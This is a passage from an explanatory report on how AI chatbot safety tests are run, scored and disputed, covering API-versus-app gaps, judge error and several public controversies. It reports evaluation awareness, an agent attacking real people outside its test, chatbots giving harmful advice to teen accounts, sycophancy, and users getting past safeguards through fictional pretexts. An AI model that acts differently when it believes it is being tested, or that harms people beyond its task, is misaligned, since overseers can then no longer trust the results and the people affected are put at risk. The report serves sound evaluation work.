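Court filings show that at least one real teenager did something similar. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that he had got around ChatGPT's warnings by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI answered that he had violated its terms of use by circumventing its protections. The two sides disagree about who was responsible, but on both accounts a vulnerable user got past the safeguards. One case can't show how common this is, but it does mean that a test with a fictional pretext isn't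 purely hypothetical.

How much damage the objection does depends on what the testers claimed, as three disputes illustrate.

#### The New York Times and "hacking"

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to train its models. As evidence, the newspaper submitted 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of its journalism. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack" its products. It said getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts, and that normal people don't use its products that way. The *Times* answered that it had simply prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles.

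If OpenAI's account of the attempts is right, the examples are poor evidence of how often ordinary readers use ChatGPT to get *Times* articles for free. They would still be strong evidence that the model can reproduce the articles, if the matching text goes beyond what the prompt supplied. A model is very unlikely to produce several paragraphs of a particular article by chance, however many times someone asks.

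In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, declined to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. The parties then fought over evidence of ordinary use. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymized conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Such usage records can help establish frequency, which the 100 examples could not.

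#### The Wall Street Journal and "manufactured" tests

In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on hundreds of conversations with chatbots on Meta's platforms. Some of its testers used accounts registered to minors, and the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with them. Meta called this use of the chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI products' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

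Meta's figure is useful because it comes from real use, and it would be strong evidence against a claim that such answers were common. It also undermines the word "hypothetical", since 0.02% is 1 response in 5,000. Most of the responses in the total presumably had nothing to do with sex, so the figure doesn't show what happened when a minor did start a sexual conversation, which is what the *Journal* had tested. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual content.

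The charge that the *Journal*'s testers had manufactured the behavior became harder to defend in August 2025, when Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The testers may have pushed harder than most teenagers would, but Meta's rules had allowed some of what they found.

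#### ChatGPT Health and the forced answer

The third dispute is more about the format of the answer than the wording of the request. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* the following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested its advice on how urgently patients need care (triage). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI said the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

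Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026). The original prompts had required the chatbot to choose one of four lettered options and discouraged it from asking questions, as in an exam. The follow-up gave five general-purpose models 17 scenarios, both in the exam format and as messages a patient might write. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages. In one set of trials, three of the models picked the right letter at most 24% of the time but recommended emergency care every time when allowed to answer in their own words.

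This objection is more fundamental than OpenAI's complaint against the *Times* or Meta's against the *Journal*. If a chatbot would tell a patient to go to the emergency room but picks the wrong letter on a form, users may never encounter the failure seen in the test. Showing even that the product can give dangerous advice would then require other evidence, such as a free-text answer with the same mistake.

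The follow-up doesn't refute the original result, because it tested general models on a smaller set of cases. It didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how much of the 52% came from the format. With an average gain of 6.4 points, other kinds of errors could still account for some of the failures. To settle the matter, someone would have to give ChatGPT Health the original 60 cases in both formats and have doctors grade the free-text answers without knowing which version of each case was used. The lettered format is still a fair test for a company that wants to build the model into software that sorts patients into categories.

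### Choosing prompts and choosing transcripts

Choosing difficult prompts is different from publishing only the worst answers, although critics of a test often object to both at once. A tester chooses prompts before seeing the results. Readers get a valid failure rate for a difficult set of prompts if the tester reports every result, but they get no rate if the tester publishes only the failures.

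Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of a tester's prompts. After 300 attempts, the tester will have about three failures. If the tester publishes only those three transcripts, they show that the chatbot can fail, but they also make it appear to fail every time.

*Safety Not Found* used deliberately hard questions, but the counts of 49, 71 and 98 include the safe answers. Newspapers quoted some of the most alarming examples, but this doesn't distort the 41%. OpenAI's complaint about tens of thousands of attempts, by contrast, concerned how the *Times* had chosen its examples after the fact. If the complaint is accurate, the 100 examples can't be used to estimate a rate, even if every prompt was natural.

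Choosing which prompts to use can also be a way of choosing which results to report. A tester may try 200 prompts in a pilot, keep the 30 that produced harmful answers, and use those as the official test. Publishing all 30 results then looks complete, even though the tester chose the prompts based on the pilot's results. A developer can skew results the other way by dropping prompts that its newest model fails, or by reporting only the test sets on which the model does well. Both sides can guard against this by fixing the list of prompts, the number of tries and the stopping rule before the test begins, and by reporting any pilot.

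### When a model recognizes the test

Artificial prompts can also change the behavior they are supposed to measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is probably being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Inconsistent details in a test environment can reveal that it is a test. Kaur found that the prompts in two public test sets resembled one another far more than they resembled real queries, which may make such sets especially easy to recognize.

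AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases tested, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were misleading.

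Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to correct the results.

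If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems. Suppose testers run 299 prompts without a failure, which would normally suggest a failure rate of at most about 1%. If the model recognized 80% of the prompts as tests and always behaved well on those, only about 60 prompts tested its ordinary behavior. The result would then suggest a failure rate of at most about 5% with real users.

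The same uncertainty affects claims that a new model is safer than an old one. After a security incident in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both compared several models and found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

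Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real can be hurt. A developer might therefore dismiss a failure by arguing that the model helped only because the 13-year-old was obviously fictional. The July incident is a reason to be skeptical of this argument. During an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

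Mythos 5 was working as an agent on a long technical task, and the 96% and 43% figures also come from tests of how a model behaves. This evidence doesn't show how often a consumer chatbot recognizes a researcher posing as a teenager. Testers could learn more by writing each request twice, once in the tidy style of a benchmark and once in the style of a real conversation, with the same harmful content in both. A lower failure rate on the tidy version would suggest that the benchmark makes the chatbot look safer than it is, although the wording itself could cause some of the difference.

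## Which version of the chatbot was tested

Two testers who send the same prompts to ChatGPT on the same day may be testing different systems. The model, its instructions and its safeguards can vary with the access route, the account, the country and the date. Developers often answer a critical test by saying the testers used the wrong version, usually the API instead of the app. This objection can invalidate the finding, but sometimes it only changes which products the finding applies to.

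### How the account, the place and the date matter

| Condition of the test | What may differ from ordinary use of the app | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| API instead of app | No app filters, age settings, parental alerts or automatic switching to a safer model | More forbidden content, but often less flattery |
| Free instead of paid account | A smaller or older model | Either direction |
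| Adult instead of teen account | No teen content limits or parental alerts | More harmful answers |
| New instead of long-used account | No memory of earlier conversations, and little behavior from which to estimate the user's age | Either direction |
| Another country | Different age checks, privacy rules and moderation | Either direction |
| Earlier date | No later fixes | Usually more failures, though an update can also add some |
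| Account not yet included in a gradual release | No new safeguard | More failures of the kind the safeguard targets |

The age on an account doesn't always determine which protections apply. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's June 2026 online-harms audit, published with McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, found that none of four major chatbots verified age at sign-up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether users are under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and the age the user gave. OpenAI applies teen settings if it estimates that a user is under 18 or is unsure. A new test account supplies few of these signals. Tests with accounts registered to 13-year-olds also can't show what happens to a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 and may get weaker protection.

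Testers usually prefer new accounts because earlier conversations could influence later ones. But many real users have long chat histories, and a chatbot that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks could tailor harmful answers to that person. All four apps in the audit had a memory feature, and some didn't let users switch it off. The researchers searched their transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, though memory could still have affected answers that didn't mention them.

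A chatbot's answers can also vary with the user's location. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, querying them from 12 locations in 13 languages. They found that the models' moderation of sensitive topics varied substantially by location. A result from an American account may therefore not hold in Ireland.

Developers also release features gradually. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI had started testing a system that can switch individual messages in a sensitive conversation to a different model. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). During such a trial, two accounts with identical settings can get different protection, and some features, such as parental alerts, may not start working as soon as a user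 sets them up.

### The app is not always safer than the API

An app's extra filters should make it stricter about forbidden content than the API, and they often do. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API. According to one of their judges, the apps moderated 18% of replies, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's.

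*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) examined 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, mostly about personal conflicts. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too much, was generally higher in the apps than through the APIs. The researchers suggest this may be partly because developers' instructions for apps often ask for warmth and support. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, how often a chatbot took the user's side in both of two opposing accounts of the same conflict. It did so in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API.

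The gap between the app and the API can also reverse between two models from the same company. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model in the app and another 14 through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. The app also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API did. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse than the API. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions they tested as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so the researchers had good reason to expect similar results.

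In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They sent each question through both the API and the app within seconds, using new browser sessions with personalization off. The models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, but the size and direction of the gap varied. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. The researchers then tried to reproduce the app's behavior by adjusting the API's settings.

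The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions to their API prompts. The average gap between the routes, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and nobody outside the companies could confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model. Still, the result means that an outsider can't simply add the right instructions to an API test and treat it as a test of the app. There is also no standard correction to apply afterwards. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim and reports gaps of more than 20 points in both directions, with GPT-4.1 scoring higher through the API and Gemini 3 Pro scoring higher on the web.

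### The 2026 online-harms audit

The Media Ecosystem Observatory designed its audit to measure how much protection an app adds. The audit covered six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian online-safety bill, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. The researchers set ten harmful goals, such as getting the chatbot to encourage disordered eating, and pursued each in English and French.

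Another model acted as the attacker. It opened with a harmless message and worked toward the harmful goal over up to 20 turns. A separate model judged each answer. The researchers collected three valid runs for each goal in each language, or 60 for each system. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the app and the API, and Meta AI only through its app because it had no public API at the time. Of the 420 attacks run in May and June 2026, 145 (35%) succeeded.

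| Chatbot | Success through the API | Success in the app | Model in the API | Model in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%) or GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%) or 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% | None available | Not identified |

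ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the researchers couldn't tell why. They had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the free app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes began a conversation with the more powerful GPT-5.5 before switching to a less powerful model. The 24-point gap could come from the change of model or from the app's added protections. The researchers saw no sign of a filter blocking any of the app conversations, but a filter or hidden instruction can act without leaving one.

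The testers chose GPT-5.3-chat because its capability lies between those of the two models in the app, but its safety may not. A smaller model might comply with harmful requests more readily, or it might give vaguer answers that the judge scores as less harmful. To isolate the effect of the app's protections, testers would need to run the same model with and without them.

Claude's comparison is easier to interpret because the API and the app both used Haiku 4.5. The attacks succeeded in one API run and four app runs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In all four of those app runs, Claude helped with creating intimate images of someone without their consent. This suggests that most of Claude's resistance came from the model itself and that the app added little detectable protection in this test.

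Meta AI's low rate instead came from a filter in the app, which blocked 87% of the runs, often at the harmless opening message, and could lock the account for 24 hours. A test of the model alone would have missed this protection. But the filter also stopped innocent messages, and the audit didn't count harmless requests that a chatbot wrongly refused. The 5% rate is evidence that the app rarely gave this attacker harmful answers, but it is little evidence of how Meta's model would have responded if the filter had let the attacks continue.

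The researchers reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. They chose it because many outside developers use it, but it may send a request to a host other than the model's developer. Part of any difference between the API and the app could therefore come from this routing.

### The same name on a different date

Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the researchers repeated all 60 API runs on it. The attacks' overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%, but the rates for particular harms changed a lot. Attacks seeking self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 runs on the older model and 4 of 12 on the newer one, while attacks seeking material to bully a child went from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. In English the overall rate rose from 57% to 77%, and in French it fell from 60% to 47%. Each category has only a few runs, so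 the exact figures are uncertain. But a developer and a critic could both report these results accurately and still disagree about whether the new version was safer, if one cited self-harm and the other cited bullying.

A model sometimes changes while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for an API version called "gpt-5-chat-latest" with results from August. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good, measured by frequency and strength. In October, the good behavior outweighed the bad by a similar factor.

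OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The timing makes the update a plausible cause of the reversal, but outsiders could not confirm this from the model's name. A developer's claim to have fixed a problem and an earlier test that found it may both be correct, because the product may have changed between them.

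### "Fake Friend" and the GPT-5 comparison

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's August 2025 report, *Fake Friend*, combined two tests. In the first, researchers opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight and one interested in drugs and alcohol. They worked through 20 planned prompts with each account and followed up on the chatbot's suggestions. Two of the accounts received harmful advice within two minutes of registration, and the third did within 20 minutes.

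For the second test, the researchers sent each of the 60 planned prompts to the API 20 times. They scored 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful. Nearly half of the harmful answers also offered a follow-up, such as a more personalized plan.

The hand-run conversations show that the app could give dangerous advice to an account registered to a child. There were only three, and the researchers adapted them as they went, so they can't show how often the app does this. The API test does give a rate, but only for those prompts sent to that model without a teen account. CCDH's summary that ChatGPT "generated harmful responses to 53% of prompts" doesn't distinguish between the two tests. The 53% is a share of API answers, and the app's rate for the same prompts could have been higher or lower.

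The distinction led to a public dispute that October, when CCDH published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. CCDH had sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API rather than ChatGPT, and that the study didn't reflect improvements OpenAI had made in early October, including an updated model, automatic switching to safer models and parental controls.

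News coverage made the result sound like a finding about the app. Booth's (2025) story in *The Guardian* was headlined *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*. OpenAI's objection is strong against the claim that the result applies to the app. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran in the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5. They tested different behavior with different prompts, so their result doesn't contradict CCDH's, but it shows that a ranking from one API test may not carry over to the app.

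The difference between the two models could also be due to chance, a possibility OpenAI didn't mention in its reply. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from GPT-5 being about 3 percentage points less harmful to 22 points more harmful. Because both models received the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could give a narrower range, but it would require the results for each prompt, not just the two totals.

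On September 16, 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app through an account registered to a 13-year-old in Ireland. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes harmful answers in those conversations, sometimes after the researchers said the request was for a presentation. OpenAI's objection therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was safe in ChatGPT. The app could give harmful answers before the October update, though these conversations don't show how often it did.

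### The 2024 election test

Companies had made the same objection a year and a half earlier. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts. They used the APIs of five models to ask each one 26 questions that a voter might have, then rated the 130 answers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of the raters found 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

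Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers. It said that when it put the same questions to Meta AI, its public app, most answers directed users to official election resources. Google said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said a planned pop-up that would send voters to a reliable website wouldn't appear through the API.

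Proof News had already acknowledged that the apps might give different answers from the APIs. It defended testing the APIs on the grounds that outside developers build apps on them, so voters could encounter these models without knowing it. Llama 2, for example, was available through other companies' chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe. When Proof News asked Meta how outside developers should handle election questions, Meta pointed to a guide for responsible use that didn't mention elections.

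About a month later, Proof News put six of the questions to the companies' free apps. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that Meta AI linked to a government website every time and that Gemini told users to search Google instead. The companies' objection was correct for those two apps. ChatGPT and Claude never directed users to the voting websites their developers had promised. Anthropic said bugs had delayed its feature, and OpenAI didn't comment.

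ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better in the app than through the API. The improvement can't be credited to the app's protections, because the tests took place weeks apart and used different models. For example, the API test of OpenAI used GPT-4, while the free app ran the older GPT-3.5. In the later Canadian audit, the model also changed along with the means of access.

### The chatbot and the prescription pilot

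A dispute in 2026 concerned whether a public chatbot was the same system as a medical service. Utah was running a pilot with the health startup Doctronic in which AI handled prescription renewals. In March, the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of an opioid painkiller and spreading conspiracy theories about vaccines. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) described the target as the AI system powering Utah's refill bot. Mindgard had a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for finding such weaknesses, as MedCity News (2026) noted, and Doctronic had a commercial interest in disputing it.

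Doctronic responded that the pilot excluded controlled substances and had safety layers that the general system lacked, according to Black & White Path's *AI Doctor Can Be Hijacked to Alter Prescription Dosage*, a blog post relaying The Register's reporting. In April 2026, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* noted that some of the pilot's safeguards were independent of the public chatbot Mindgard had used.

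Mindgard's test is good evidence that someone could manipulate the public chatbot, but it doesn't show that a manipulated dose could become a prescription in Utah. The opioid example is especially weak evidence of that, because the pilot excludes opioids. Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the 190 drugs eligible for renewal include blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

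Evidence from ordinary use of the pilot doesn't settle the question either. The head of Utah's AI office said that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious and often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Utah's commerce department had said that Doctronic's data showed the AI's recommendations matching doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Both statements concern routine renewals, in which patients presumably weren't trying to deceive the system. Someone with access to the pilot could resolve the dispute by repeating Mindgard's attacks on it with invented patients and checking whether any altered prescription got past the added safeguards.

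### When the objection defeats a finding

The objection that testers used the wrong version is enough to reject claims about versions they didn't test. Even if every answer is genuine, an API test alone can't establish how often the app gives harmful answers, whether a parental alert works, or which company has the safest app.

Filters that exist only in the developer's own app don't refute a finding about the model, or about other companies' products that use the API without adding protection of their own. Those companies may be responsible for adding safeguards, but their users still face the risk if they don't.

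A developer that raises the objection can usually test it more easily than anyone else. It can run the critics' prompts in the app, under the same kind of account, and publish the number of harmful answers. Meta did part of this in 2024 when it reran the election questions, but it reported only that a "majority" of the answers were appropriate. Without such results, the objection is a reason to be unsure about the app but doesn't show that it is safe.

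Of 113 studies of sycophancy in a review cited by Klem and Peters, 96% tested models mainly through APIs. A developer that argues API tests can't show how its app fails also can't use a good API score as proof that the app is safe.

### Why testers use the API anyway

The API is cheap and fast. The Media Ecosystem Observatory spent about $42 on some 26,000 API requests for its entire audit, including the judging. For the app conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants copied and pasted each message by hand. Software can operate an app instead, but Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited theirs to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the service or triggering bot detection. At that rate, 1,200 answers would take about a day. The companies' terms may also forbid automation, and checks on new accounts make it hard to create a new account for every conversation.

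An API also gives testers more control, which helps when they are studying a model or comparing two. They can start each conversation without any memory, set how random the answers are, and often select a dated version of a model. A sensible compromise is to run the full set of prompts through the API and a random subset in the app on the same day. The subset will show whether the app's results differ greatly from the API's before the testers publish a claim about the app, though it won't explain the difference.

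### What a report should record

Besides the route, the account type, the age on the account, the settings and the date, someone who wants to rerun a test needs to know:

- any intermediary between the testers and the API, such as OpenRouter
- the exact model name shown in each conversation, including any switch partway through
- when any parent's account was linked
- the country and language, and whether the testers used software to appear to be in that country
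- how old the account was, what it had been used for, and whether memory was on
- whether web search was on and, for the API, any added instructions
- every prompt and reply in order, including refusals, blocks, warnings and failed attempts

Companies don't usually disclose the exact model behind each answer or which trial features an account has, so outsiders can't fully record which version they tested. Even a complete record wouldn't guarantee the same result in a rerun. In the online-harms audit, the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others for 27% of the 140 combinations of goal, language, chatbot and route. Some of that variation came from the attacker, which wrote new messages each time. Testers therefore need to reuse the original prompts and make several attempts before a different result is good evidence that the chatbot has changed.

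## How answers are scored and what counts as a failure

Two teams can read the same transcripts and report different failure rates. One may count any answer that contains dangerous information as a failure, while the other counts only answers that would give someone real help. They may also differ on whether to report failures per answer or per conversation. Each choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which ones the testers made.

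### From an answer to a failure rate

Scoring starts with a written standard the judge uses to decide what counts as a failure. The word "harmful" is too vague. Suppose someone asks how to fast for a week, and the chatbot explains how, warns that it is dangerous and adds a helpline number. The standard has to specify whether the warning makes the answer acceptable, and whether it matters if the information is incomplete, wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of attacks on models seldom set out such criteria. Without them, nobody can measure a judge's accuracy, because there is no agreed right answer to compare its decisions with.

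A judge then applies the standard to each answer. The simplest judge is a program that looks for set phrases, such as the wording of a typical refusal. A model with grading instructions can handle more varied answers, and people can handle the hardest ones but take much longer.

To find out whether a standard is clear enough, testers can have two judges score the same answers separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, but only 20 answers are on both lists. The judges agree on 940 answers, or 94%, mostly because both passed the obviously safe ones. Two judges who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

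κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example κ is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than expected by chance. Even a high κ doesn't prove that the judges are right. Two copies of the same model may agree because they make the same mistakes.

If the judge grades answers on a scale, the tester also has to decide which scores count as failures. Suppose 4% of answers score 5 on a five-point severity scale, 6% score 4 and 10% score 3. The failure rate is 4%, 10% or 20%, depending on whether the cutoff is 5, 4 or 3. Setting the cutoff in advance prevents the tester from choosing the most convenient figure. People who agree on every score may still disagree about what failure rate is tolerable for the product as a whole.

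Finally, the tester combines the scores into one failure rate, counted either per answer or per conversation. If a test has 100 conversations with 20 answers each, and half of the conversations contain exactly one harmful answer while the rest contain none, the failure rate is 2.5% per answer and 50% per conversation.

### Whose standard?

A tester can base the definition of failure on the developer's policy, the judgment of subject experts, or the tester's own view of what a chatbot should never do.

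The developer's own policy is the natural standard for testing whether a product does what the company promised. The company can hardly object to its own rules, but weak rules let bad answers pass. Under the internal rules that Meta dropped in 2025, some romantic conversations with children would have counted as acceptable. Reviewers and the developer may also disagree about what the developer intended, which is part of the dispute over Study Hours, a feature of ChatGPT for Teens.

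Testers can misapply a policy too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study in which Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, each meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Even without any attempt to bypass safeguards, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and with more than 80% in some categories. But many of the prompts were harmless. Some in the adult-content category were requests for tips on using adult dating apps or for explanations of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80% on political activities as evidence that OpenAI's models broke its ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten prompts in that category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a developer could rightly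 have objected that most of the answers were not clear violations.

Clinical or legal experts can apply a standard that doesn't depend on the company's rules. In the ChatGPT Health study, doctors decided which cases were emergencies, so a wrong answer was a medical error even if OpenAI's policy allowed it. Expert judgment also has limits. A doctor can say a diet is dangerous without knowing how many teenagers would follow it, and a lawyer may find nothing unlawful in an answer that could get someone killed.

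Campaign groups often set their own standards. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate measured "actionable assistance" in their test of violent scenarios, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). In *Safety Not Found*, the same group, under a new name, counted information that could enable self-harm as a failure even when it came with a warning. That choice is defensible because a warning may not deter a determined teenager. But someone who thinks a frank answer with a helpline is better than a refusal will count fewer failures in the same transcripts. Testers can make their results useful to both kinds of reader by scoring every answer under both standards and publishing both rates.

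### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

When failures are rare, most of the answers that a fairly accurate judge flags can be safe. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers are failures, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 safe answers, so only about 15% of the flagged answers are real failures.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
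|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

The judge reports a failure rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 90 of its 585 flags (15%) are right. In general,

reported rate = (*s* × true rate) + (*f* × (1 − true rate))

where *s* is the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate were 40%, the same judge would report 39%, and 92% of its flags would be right. A judge that works well for a red team with many successes may therefore be useless for measuring rare failures in ordinary use.

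A tester who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate of false flags. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of safe answers instead of 5%, a reported rate of 5.9% implies a true rate of about 2.2%, more than double the first estimate. Having people check all 585 flagged answers is safer. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm 90 failures and report a rate of 0.9%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed ten failures.

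Several judges can also do better than one. If three judges of this quality make independent errors, requiring at least two to flag an answer would catch 97% of failures and wrongly flag only 0.7% of safe answers. Requiring only one flag would catch nearly every failure but wrongly flag 14% of safe answers.

Judge error is especially troublesome in comparisons, because a judge may be better at scoring one chatbot than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. The judge scores 80% of answers correctly for each system, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. It catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, while it catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers. Testers who checked only the judge's overall accuracy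 would miss this difference.

Real judges have made errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that some attacks confuse a model into making up answers, which common judges then count as successes. They recommend that testers publish a judge's error rates separately for each system and, where relevant, each method of attack.

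### One success in ten attempts

Suppose a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it. If a tester sends it ten times and counts the prompt as a failure when at least one answer is harmful, the chance of a failure is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If each attempt to make a chatbot fail has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries once has a 5% chance of causing a failure, but someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of causing at least one, and with 50 attempts the chance is 92%. The same chatbot can therefore receive very different scores depending on how many attempts the test allows.

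Calculating a ten-attempt failure rate from a single-attempt rate alone requires the attempts to be independent, with the same chance of a harmful answer each time. An average of 5% over a set of prompts doesn't guarantee that. If one prompt in 20 always produces a harmful answer and the other 19 never do, the failure rate is 5% whether each prompt is tried once or ten times. Readers can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the risk varies among prompts.

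Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently each time, a chatbot that never fails will appear to fail at least once on about 40% of prompts after ten attempts at each.

### When attack success rates can be compared

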